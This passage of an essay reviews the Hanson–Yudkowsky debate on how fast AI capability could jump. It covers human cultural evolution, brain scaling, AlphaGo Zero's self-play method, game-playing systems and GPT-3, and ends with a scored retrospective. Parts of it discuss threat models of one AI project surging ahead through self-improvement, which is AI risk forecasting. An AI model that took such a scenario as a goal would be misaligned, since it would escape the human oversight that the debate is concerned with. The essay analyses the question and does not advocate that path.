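The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the fullest case for Hanson's side. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he collects stories of European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in central Australia in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people prepared in ways that made it safe. The two men had large brains and a strong motive to survive, but they did not know how to prepare the plant. Henrich argues that people survive on long chains of inherited practice that no individual could work out, and that many people who follow these practices can't explain why they work.

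He and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna also studied accumulation in the laboratory. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 2014, students learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software and wrote instructions for the next round of students. Some students saw the work of one predecessor and others saw the work of five. Over ten rounds, skill rose only among those who saw the work of five. Both groups had the same kind of brain, so the difference came from how many people each student could learn from.

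The timing of human history also favours culture. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time between, people had brains much like modern ones but lived by hunting and gathering. Better brains may have been necessary for farming and everything after it, but they did not lead to these developments quickly.

Researchers dispute Henrich's best-known historical example, Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the islanders later gave up bone tools and fishing. Henrich argued that their population had become too small to maintain complicated skills, because imperfect copying gradually degrades a skill unless somebody occasionally improves on it. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that neither archaeology nor studies of recent hunter-gatherers shows a reliable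 link between population size and complex tools. The Tasmanians may have changed their tools because their climate and food had changed. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more broadly that people also succeed by reasoning about cause and effect. Even the Yandruwandha's inherited way of preparing nardoo required somebody to notice that it helped.

Some mathematics supports Hanson's threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first mistake comes after an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, counting the failed one. That is ten attempts at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. A small improvement in copying can therefore make traditions last much longer. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) draws on simulations of this effect by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in his essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A reader objected that catching a fish is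 easier to teach than building a house, so even if each skill becomes teachable abruptly, the number of teachable skills could rise gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, but suspected that accurate copying matters more when one skill depends on another.

If content were nearly everything, an ape raised among people should come close to a person. Researchers have tried this several times, most successfully with Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with human carers in Georgia. In tests that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published in 1993, he responded correctly to about 72% of 660 spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. Human surroundings had clearly helped him a great deal, but the girl's language was only starting to develop, and Kanzi's never came near that of an ordinary four-year-old. Hanson acknowledged in 2019 that apes seem to lack something they need for culture.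 So a human without culture achieves little, while an ape with access to it gets further than other apes and then stops. Since the human lead depends on both brains and culture, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

### Is the human brain a new design?

Hanson said in the same conversation that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view of intelligence. The most obvious difference is that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected in a primate brain of that size. She has described it as a scaled-up primate brain, unusual mainly for the number of neurons in its cortex, the folded outer layer.

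Other findings suggest some reorganisation. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues compared humans, chimpanzees and macaques on a bundle of fibres that, in people, links language areas. The human bundle was larger and reached much further into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Geneticists have also found genes that only humans have, including ARHGAP11B, which makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky mentioned a type of neuron that chimpanzees might lack. He probably meant von Economo neurons, which chimpanzees and other great apes also have.

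The evidence fits Hanson's view in that nothing here resembles the invention of a new kind of mind, but it fits his emphasis on content less well. If the main change was a larger brain of the same type, the nearest equivalent in a computer is more compute, not more content. A few genes that increase the number of neurons would be a very small change to the design with very large effects, but not an insight into thinking.

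Culture and brain size may also have driven each other. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Among zoo animals kept in similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better. The researchers suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others comes under stronger selection for learning in general. Two species are a small sample, however, and they differ in other ways. In a 2018 computer model by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, brains and knowledge could increase each other, but runaway growth of the human kind occurred only under narrow conditions, which included accurate copying. If that is right, neither better brains nor culture alone caused the human leap.

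### Would AI developers meet the same jump?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a reason to expect no such jump in AI, whatever had caused the human one. Christiano had by then taken over much of Hanson's side of the argument, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He argued that chimpanzees slightly better at science or at accumulating culture did not have many more offspring, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities. An ability that nobody has worked on may be easy to improve a great deal. Natural selection also acts on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge, and it doesn't favor traits for benefits that only distant descendants will receive. Once conditions changed and selection began to favor these abilities, they improved very fast.

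Unlike evolution, AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful. Christiano argued that they should therefore pick up the easy improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise more evenly. His argument would work just as well if Hanson were wrong about culture and a new brain design had made all the difference, provided that evolution had not been selecting for one.

Ngo doubted both halves of this argument. He very roughly estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Perhaps other species lack advanced culture because it is little use without other human abilities. In that case, humans' sudden advance had nothing to do with what evolution was selecting for, and AI could advance suddenly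 too. Developers can also overlook useful ideas for years, as when most of the field turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). If computing becomes much cheaper in the meantime, the neglected idea may produce a bigger jump when somebody tries it.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano with the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra. Years of physics make the subject easy, so a plot of the physicist's algebra ability alone would show a sudden leap, but only because the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before. Shah asked whether a monkey with a little more culture than its neighbours would have more children. If not, evolution was not selecting for culture, whereas developers do select for intelligence. Ngo replied that developers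 may select for intelligence and still spend long periods looking in the wrong place.

Shah has the stronger argument about evolution. Ngo's worry about developers is harder to dismiss, because they often train for something other than what they want. His example was GPT-3, an early large language model that was trained to predict text and turned out to have other skills. Christiano answered that this happens within a single training run, while the field as a whole keeps choosing the methods that prove most useful. Measurements are needed to tell whether that has made progress smooth.

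Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that it did not matter what evolution had selected for. He argued that selection for making hand axes and outwitting rivals had produced brains that could later build nuclear power stations, while adding rather few genes to an ape. He concluded that some small design changes must bring very general ability, and that AI developers could come across one too. This is a fair inference about what is possible but weaker as a forecast, because the power stations came hundreds of thousands of years after the brains, and their builders had inherited a great deal of knowledge.

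Quintin Pope (2023) extends Hanson's explanation of the leap in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden surge in AI capability. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and they change slightly in each generation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, Pope calculates, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, humans took off when they found a way to pass on what they learned, and individual brains did not have to improve suddenly.

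AI developers waste far less learning than this. They put most of their compute into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and discarding them after each slight change to the design. They often start a new model from scratch, but each generation uses far more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering the compute spent on all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the compute used for the newest. Pope therefore sees no unused reserve a billion times larger than what developers already use, and he wants forecasters to stop citing evolution as evidence about the pace of AI.

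*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to that last step, arguing that if explaining one development ruled out every comparison with evolution, the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute Pope's narrower point that anyone who expects a jump in AI has to name a different cause. Pope names two himself. AI systems could take over AI research, or they could seek out new training data for the skills they lack. He thinks either might bring a fast takeoff, though a less abrupt one than the human case.

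Pope's contrast is also slightly overstated for both humans and language models. As Herrmann and colleagues note, some other apes pass on behaviour socially, so passing on learning did not begin with humans. A language model can learn a new task from the text in front of it, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless someone saves the result and trains on it. Nobody knows how much a system would gain by keeping that learning.

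The human case is a better precedent for a lasting lead than Hanson's other examples. He pointed out that when farming and industry spread, latecomers still made big gains by copying, whereas chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor trade with them. Humans therefore kept nearly the whole benefit. For an AI project to do the same, its rivals would have to be as unable to learn from it as chimpanzees were to learn from people. Rival laboratories hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so a jump in one system's ability would not by itself stop the others from learning from it.

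## What did AlphaGo Zero show, and what did it leave open?

Until 2017, humans were the only example either side had of a mind that builds up a large body of knowledge for itself. In October of that year DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that did something similar within the board game Go. It started with the rules and no examples of human play. After three days of training, it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for architecture, but Hanson thought it showed very little.

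### How the program learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player may have more than 300 possible moves on a turn, and a game can last more than 200 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used two neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself.

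*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's single network. For any position, the network gives a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* for the likely result. The value runs from −1, a certain loss for the player whose turn it is, to +1, a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

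Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. The second is a bonus, which is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability and shrinks each time the search tries the move. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages for all the moves that led there. The moves the search tries most often are usually much stronger than the ones the network would have picked alone.

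The network can therefore learn from the search. Each search yields π, the share of visits that each move received, and the end of the game yields *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training brings *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z* by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

*loss* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second sums −π log *p* over all the moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games (θ stands for all the weights, and *c* is 0.0001).

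Suppose that early in a game the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and gives the position a value of +0.2. The search finds that A leads to good positions, so it runs 1,120 simulations on A, 320 on B and 160 on C. The shares in π are then 70%, 20% and 10%. The program picks a move at random in those proportions, which keeps its openings varied. The player whose turn it was eventually loses, so *z* is −1. The value term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The move term is 1.83, and it would have been 0.80 if the network's probabilities had matched π exactly.

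A training step then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss on this position and 2,047 others from recent games. When a similar position comes up again, the network will rate A higher and predict a less favorable result. One lost game is weak evidence about any one position in it, but over millions of games the errors average out. Better guesses also help the search find better moves in the same 1,600 simulations, and these moves become the next training targets.

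### What the tests found

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. That network beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all sixty of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, by 89 games to 11.

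Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The hardware in the table is graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's own AI chips (TPUs).

| Program | Trained on human games? | Hardware used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
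| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | – | 3,055 |

To compare self-play with human examples, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human games. This network played better at first, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right against 49% for the network trained by self-play for three days. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a way of playing that differs in kind from people's.

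That comparison is a little unfair to human knowledge, because the database held amateur games and the second network only imitated them. AlphaGo Master is a better test of what human games can add. It had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-coded features. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. These figures are a rough guide, since Master and Zero may have differed in size or length of training, but they suggest that most of the improvement came before DeepMind gave up human games. Human games were no longer necessary by 2017, but they had probably not limited the program's strength very much.

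Another experiment isolated the effect of network design. DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million games of self-play. Two had separate policy and value networks, as in AlphaGo Lee, and two had merged ones. Within each pair, one used the older type of layer and the other used residual layers, which add their input to their output so that each layer only has to learn a correction. Residual layers raised playing strength by over 600 points, and merging the networks raised it by about another 600. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games.

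These are large gains for two simple ideas, and they can't be due to better data, because every network learned from the same games. They are the best evidence for Yudkowsky in the paper. However, the residual networks also had 39 layers in their main part, compared with twelve in the older design, so some of their gain probably came from size. DeepMind took residual layers from research on image recognition, which shows that a good idea about network design can be useful well beyond its original task, as Yudkowsky would expect, and that such ideas spread between teams, as Hanson would.

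AlphaGo Zero still used search, though Yudkowsky's description can suggest otherwise. He contrasted the older AlphaGo, whose networks fed into a search, with AlphaGo Zero's "one neural net that selects moves". DeepMind had removed only the rollouts, in which earlier versions judged a position by quickly playing the game out to the end. Without the search, the network's rating falls by 2,130 points, to slightly below that of the AlphaGo of 2015.

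His post also begins by saying that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs and becomes superhuman after three days. The four TPUs are for playing matches. Training used 64 GPUs to adjust the weights and many more machines to produce the games. At 0.4 seconds a move and, say, 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take one machine about twelve years. To finish in three days, DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at a time. AlphaGo Zero is therefore no evidence that a small project could do the same on a few chips.

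### The exchanges of 2016 and 2017

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about the earlier AlphaGo. In March 2016, as it was about to take a 3–0 lead over Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that everything about its rise matched his "local" model, in which one company with a big insight leaps ahead of everyone else. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best open-source programs, though it did reuse tree search.

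Yudkowsky recalled pointing out in 2008 that AI companies did not trade ready-made components of minds. Hanson had replied that they would start to do so as the technology improved. By 2016 the technology had improved, but Yudkowsky saw no sign of this trade. He also cited DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which learned dozens of video games from the pixels on the screen without needing specialists in each game. After he wrote the post, AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and he added a warning that the loss partly invalidated the post, mainly his claim that AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were moves too good for people to understand.

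Hanson replied that a single firm often makes a sudden advance in one product, while nations grow much more steadily because they combine the work of many firms. He compared a Go program to a product and an AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy to a nation, so he expected such an AI to come from many teams that shared a great deal. He asked anyone who disagreed to collect data on software innovations and show that those in AI were unusually large and general. The request was reasonable, but his analogy assumes that a wide range of abilities requires many separate improvements. Yudkowsky offered the human brain, his main example, as evidence that one improvement could raise many abilities together.

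In October 2017 Yudkowsky made a stronger case. People had spent centuries developing Go tactics and standard openings, which experts taught to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that such bodies of knowledge would prevent an AI from rapidly gaining ability in many fields at once. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the previous version, and that a single laboratory had built it without components from a wider market. He said that any rival that couldn't copy it lacked either TPUs or expertise in using ideas that were already public.

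Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind had largely stopped testing them against people. This had happened without any AI improving its own design, although such self-improvement had been central to his argument for foom. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

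During those two years, however, DeepMind's researchers built several versions and changed the design between them, so the progress did not come from a single system improving on its own. Only the training of a finished design happened within days, and it used a great deal of compute.

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that do better than people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a straight line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. So he didn't think that finding another tool, or even the last one anybody needed, would let one team overtake the world. He wrote that the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be, and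 AlphaGo Zero was not broad.

One of Hanson's readers objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than one new tool in a collection. Earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of parts, and DeepMind had made its program stronger by removing parts. Hanson should have given this result more weight, because his rule that hard problems need complicated combinations had just failed in a case where it seemed secure. Another reader suggested that a long run of AI systems that grew more capable without growing more complex would be stronger evidence, but a single program could not show such a trend.

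Yudkowsky's point about one laboratory being ahead has weakened with time. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Eric Jang describes rebuilding AlphaGo while on sabbatical. He credits KataGo, an open-source program released by 2020, with cutting the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch about fortyfold. Jang says that someone with AI coding tools and a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a team of scientists and millions of dollars. DeepMind had made copying easier by publishing its method. Yudkowsky observed in 2016 that it was free to publish because the world was not at stake. A developer with more to gain from secrecy might keep its lead for longer.

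### Why Go suited the method

Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards programs that become superhuman in the hardest fields with no human input, because human knowledge can be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. The program did have some built-in knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list in their paper. It had the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its network suited the grid of the board, and it used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one.

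Knowing the exact rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a great advantage. The rules let its search simulate perfectly the position that any move would produce, and they determined the winner without human judgement. Self-play supplied an opponent that was always about as strong as the learner. Most tasks outside games lack at least one of these advantages. A chemist can't learn the result of a new reaction by imagining it, and a company can't run the same year of business five million times to see which strategy wins. Developers who apply reinforcement learning to language models have to find a substitute for the game result.

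Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn it. He wrote that Hanson's side might now say the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly. If so, he said, they should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, since the world would end if it were false. This is a fair demand, but AlphaGo Zero can't test the assumption, because everything there is to know about Go follows from the rules. By contrast, as one of Yudkowsky's readers noted, someone who has never been to China can know about it only from what other people have said or written, however well they reason.

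Another reader tried to compare how efficiently people and the program learned from experience. A serious player who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000 games. Multiplying that by a guess of 120 million players in history gives about five trillion games, roughly a million times as many as the 4.9 million AlphaGo Zero played. The program therefore needed far less experience than humanity as a whole, but more than a hundred times as much as one serious player gets in a lifetime.

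Neither comparison is quite fair. Human players learn from what earlier players found out, and other readers replied that strong players improve mostly by analysing positions and solving problems, so counting games leaves out much of their practice. It also leaves out much of AlphaGo Zero's practice, because the program ran 1,600 simulations for every move.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Chess seemed a harder test for the method because the existing programs were much better. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that human experts had been refining them for decades. One of Yudkowsky's readers expected a program like AlphaGo to lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, on equal hardware. Chess rewards fast calculation, and just counting the pieces shows fairly well who is ahead. Within weeks, DeepMind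 announced that AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, had beaten Stockfish after about a day of training.

The reader was impressed but not convinced. They estimated that AlphaZero's four TPUs had about 5,000 times the processing power of the computer running Stockfish, and thought Stockfish might have won with that much extra speed. This doubt about hardware was reasonable at the time. The reader also suggested that chess programs might play best without a neural network, but this has not held up, since Stockfish's developers added one in 2020.

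DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (Silver et al., 2018). The learning method was general, but each trained network could play only its own game. The method is close to what Hanson meant by a simple general tool. But it could replace decades of separate work on chess and shogi, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour because Hanson had expected that kind of detailed work to be hard to replace.

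In 2019 DeepMind went further with MuZero, which learns its own model of what follows from each move and searches with that instead of the rules of the game. The model predicts only what the search needs: the immediate reward, the best next moves and the likely final result. MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and it also did very well on 57 Atari games, where the program has no rules to search with. So a search can work without a ready-made simulator. But MuZero still needed a real game that it could play as often as its developers liked, at no risk and with an exact score.

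### Did StarCraft and Dota 2 need human data?

The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 are more like the outside world than Go is, because players act in real time and see only part of the map. A game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's program made around 20,000 decisions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts both games as slight evidence for Hanson, saying that neither DeepMind's StarCraft program nor OpenAI's Dota program could train without starting from human data. The papers on the two programs support this claim for StarCraft but not for Dota 2.

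DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, learned from both human games and its own, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It finished its training in a league of programs that played against one another. DeepMind (2019) states that all the programs that started the league had already been trained to imitate human players through supervised learning. AlphaStar also used statistics from recorded human games to guide decisions such as the order of constructing buildings. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is not clearly superhuman. AlphaStar's use of human data doesn't prove that every program would need it.

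OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by self-play. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. They contrast this with AlphaStar's league, in which programs trained to beat particular groups of the others. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although 29 teams beat it. All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

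People did help OpenAI Five in other ways. A reward only for winning would arrive very rarely in so long a game, so the team drew on their familiarity with the game to add smaller rewards and penalties for events such as collecting resources or losing a character. Berner and colleagues say that these additions were important for successful training. Programmers also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters buy equipment, and the paper thanks a writer of Dota guides for help with these. This is human content, but much less than a large collection of recorded games contains. The team believed that the program could eventually do better without the fixed rules.

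OpenAI Five is also weak evidence for architecture. Its network was mainly a single layer of a type from 1997, and its training method was already in use elsewhere. Berner and colleagues call scale the key ingredient. The model was 20 times larger than the original AlphaGo and trained for 25 times as long. This fits Hanson's 2011 observation that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

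The project also depended on a lot of detailed engineering. During ten months of training, the team made more than twenty major changes to the program or its version of the game, and built tools to carry over what the program had learned. A new copy trained from scratch on the final setup needed only about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. The researchers say this second run would have been impossible without the lessons of the first. Many of these lessons were small, such as how quickly to send new games to the machines that adjusted the weights. Hanson had argued that most progress comes from such details.

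Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies could run at once. They did not list human examples as a condition, but running that many copies requires an accurate simulator that takes little compute, and nobody has one for most of the work in an economy.

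## How did each side read GPT-3 and the models that followed?

Language models did not need a simulator because they learned from text that people had already written. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. After seeing a few examples of a task, such as translating a sentence, it could often do the task correctly without further training. Both men had reason to be surprised. Hanson had thought it unlikely that a system with such a simple design would have such a wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky had treated human writing and compute as secondary, but GPT-3 owed its abilities to huge amounts of both.

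### What Yudkowsky claimed and what he conceded

In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said that an ordinary transformer with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised programs, and that a year later it became substantially better just because OpenAI had made it bigger.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2021, in one of several written conversations with Richard Ngo. He said Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, because Hanson thought developers would have to train systems for many separate fields, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky recalled answering that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had argued for, and it generalised more widely. He said reality was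 "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between the two men's positions. Elsewhere in the conversations, he claimed that he had done better in the debate than Hanson.

Yudkowsky conceded a little when he and Ngo returned to the subject. When Ngo asked how far GPT-3 supported Christiano's view, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought close to Christiano's. He meant Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Yudkowsky did not spell the viewpoint out, but it is roughly that the same kind of network keeps becoming more capable as developers train it on a larger scale. He credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3. He still did not believe that developers could reach human-level performance just by extending the design to 300 trillion weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and training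 it on ten trillion samples.

This admission weakens Yudkowsky's larger claim. OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with few new ideas, mainly by making the network more than a hundred times larger. Amodei's view explains both that gain and the simple design, and it attributes much of the progress to scale, whereas Yudkowsky's argument with Hanson had been about insight.

Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky could not think of any particular prediction and said his theory was not supposed to supply them. He thought GPT-3 had a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". In his view, even a successor that could hold its own against an economics professor, using points it had read elsewhere, would be unable to do science. Ngo suggested giving someone at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics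 textbook for a month, then comparing that person with GPT-3 on questions such as what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, so for a fair comparison the person should study something like a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation. They did not agree on a test, and Ngo remarked that Yudkowsky's position made it hard to find one.

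In follow-up comments, Yudkowsky made a smaller concession to Christiano. He paraphrased Christiano as arguing that evolution went straight to a jet engine because it was not selecting for speed, while an industry that profits from speed would build propeller planes first. Yudkowsky accepted a weak version of this argument and called GPT-3 a paper aeroplane, something evolution could not have made. He did not accept that such intermediate systems would transform the economy before a far more capable one arrived.

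In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes the book's thesis, which is about the danger if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Because the thesis is conditional, it doesn't commit Yudkowsky to the view that current techniques will produce superintelligence, or to a view on whether architecture or accumulated knowledge would be responsible if they did.

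### What Hanson granted

Hanson responded to the new systems in *Foom Update* (2022), after some people had urged him to revise his views. He described them as simple designs that used basic algorithms and very large datasets to produce models with enormous numbers of weights. He found their performance and their wide range of tasks impressive. He granted that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems, and he did not measure that influence in either the new systems or the earlier ones.

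Hanson saw little support for foom in the new models. The best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a future in which one system is far ahead. (Kokotajlo had estimated in 2021 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else.) The new models also did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", the process that drives the classic foom scenario. Hanson did not put much weight on any of this, because he thought AI with broader and higher abilities than a human brain was still a long way off.

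Hanson's reasons for thinking human-level AI was a long way off have held up badly. He had asked researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and concluded that the rest might take centuries. Christiano criticised this method in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a forum post that accused Yudkowsky of implying that he had a great forecasting record. Readers were soon arguing about Hanson's record too. One of Hanson's experts, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress on analogical reasoning, a rate at which reaching human level would take 400 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles like those Mitchell's own program had worked on, and it got nine right. In the tenth, "a" became "ab" and the model had to change "z" in the same way. It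 answered "z b", but Christiano thought the intended answer was "z y". Letter puzzles are a narrow test, but a field centuries from its goal should not have come so close to solving them within a few years.

Hanson's remark about self-improvement described the systems of 2022, and one of his readers replied at the time that a "human-assisted" foom might already be under way, because modular software and easier testing were helping people improve AI faster. Developers now also use language models to write code for new ones. Christiano argued in the same comments that such help fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's, since companies were selling their coding tools to everyone instead of keeping them private.

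### Scoring the debate claim by claim

In 2023, a writer called 1a3orn published the LessWrong retrospective that scores the debate's predictions. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for claims that could be judged on strong evidence from the following fifteen years, and asked whether that evidence would have been more surprising to someone who held Hanson's view or to someone who held Yudkowsky's. The table lists each result and its main complication.

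| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Knows almost nothing about the world | A reasonable approach | Yudkowsky, clearly | Cyc found paying customers |
| Brain copies or AI first? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men were very unsure about timing |
| Sharing between AI systems | Hard, so gains stay local | Easier as designs converge | Hanson, clearly | Developers mostly train new models from scratch |
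| Compute | Matters less than algorithms | A main source of success | Hanson, clearly | Compute is of little use without a method that can exploit it |
| Human content | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Unclear, perhaps Hanson by a little | Go and language models point in opposite directions |
| Simple designs | One simple design generalises widely | Broad ability needs many parts | Unclear | Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to find in the text |
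| Number of insights | About ten | A great many, mostly small | Hanson, on one reading | GPT-4 may be GPT-3 with more compute |

The disagreement over Cyc is the easiest to judge. Hanson had expected AIs to use Cyc's hand-entered facts well before they could use ordinary human writing, as the programmer Zack Davis pointed out under Jotto999's post. Language models can use ordinary writing and have never needed Cyc. The evidence on whether AI or brain copies would come first also favours Yudkowsky, but both men had given very wide ranges of dates. Hanson wrote in 2022 that he had learned little from the new systems about which would come first. That is hard to accept when AI has advanced so much and 1a3orn finds brain copies as distant as they were in 2008.

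On whether AIs could share what they learn, Yudkowsky had imagined two AIs of the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time. They would form their own concepts of it, and their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that most new technologies start in many different forms and then converge. 1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner because most of the field converged on neural networks and then on the transformer, and because an improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text. Readers objected that two language models still can't easily exchange what they know. Averaging their weights works only if they began as the same network and shared the early part of their training. Yudkowsky was largely right that minds that learn separately can't easily share knowledge, but Hanson was right that the industry would converge. Hanson's point matters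 more for forecasting a local gain, because a rival can copy a published method without access to anyone's weights.

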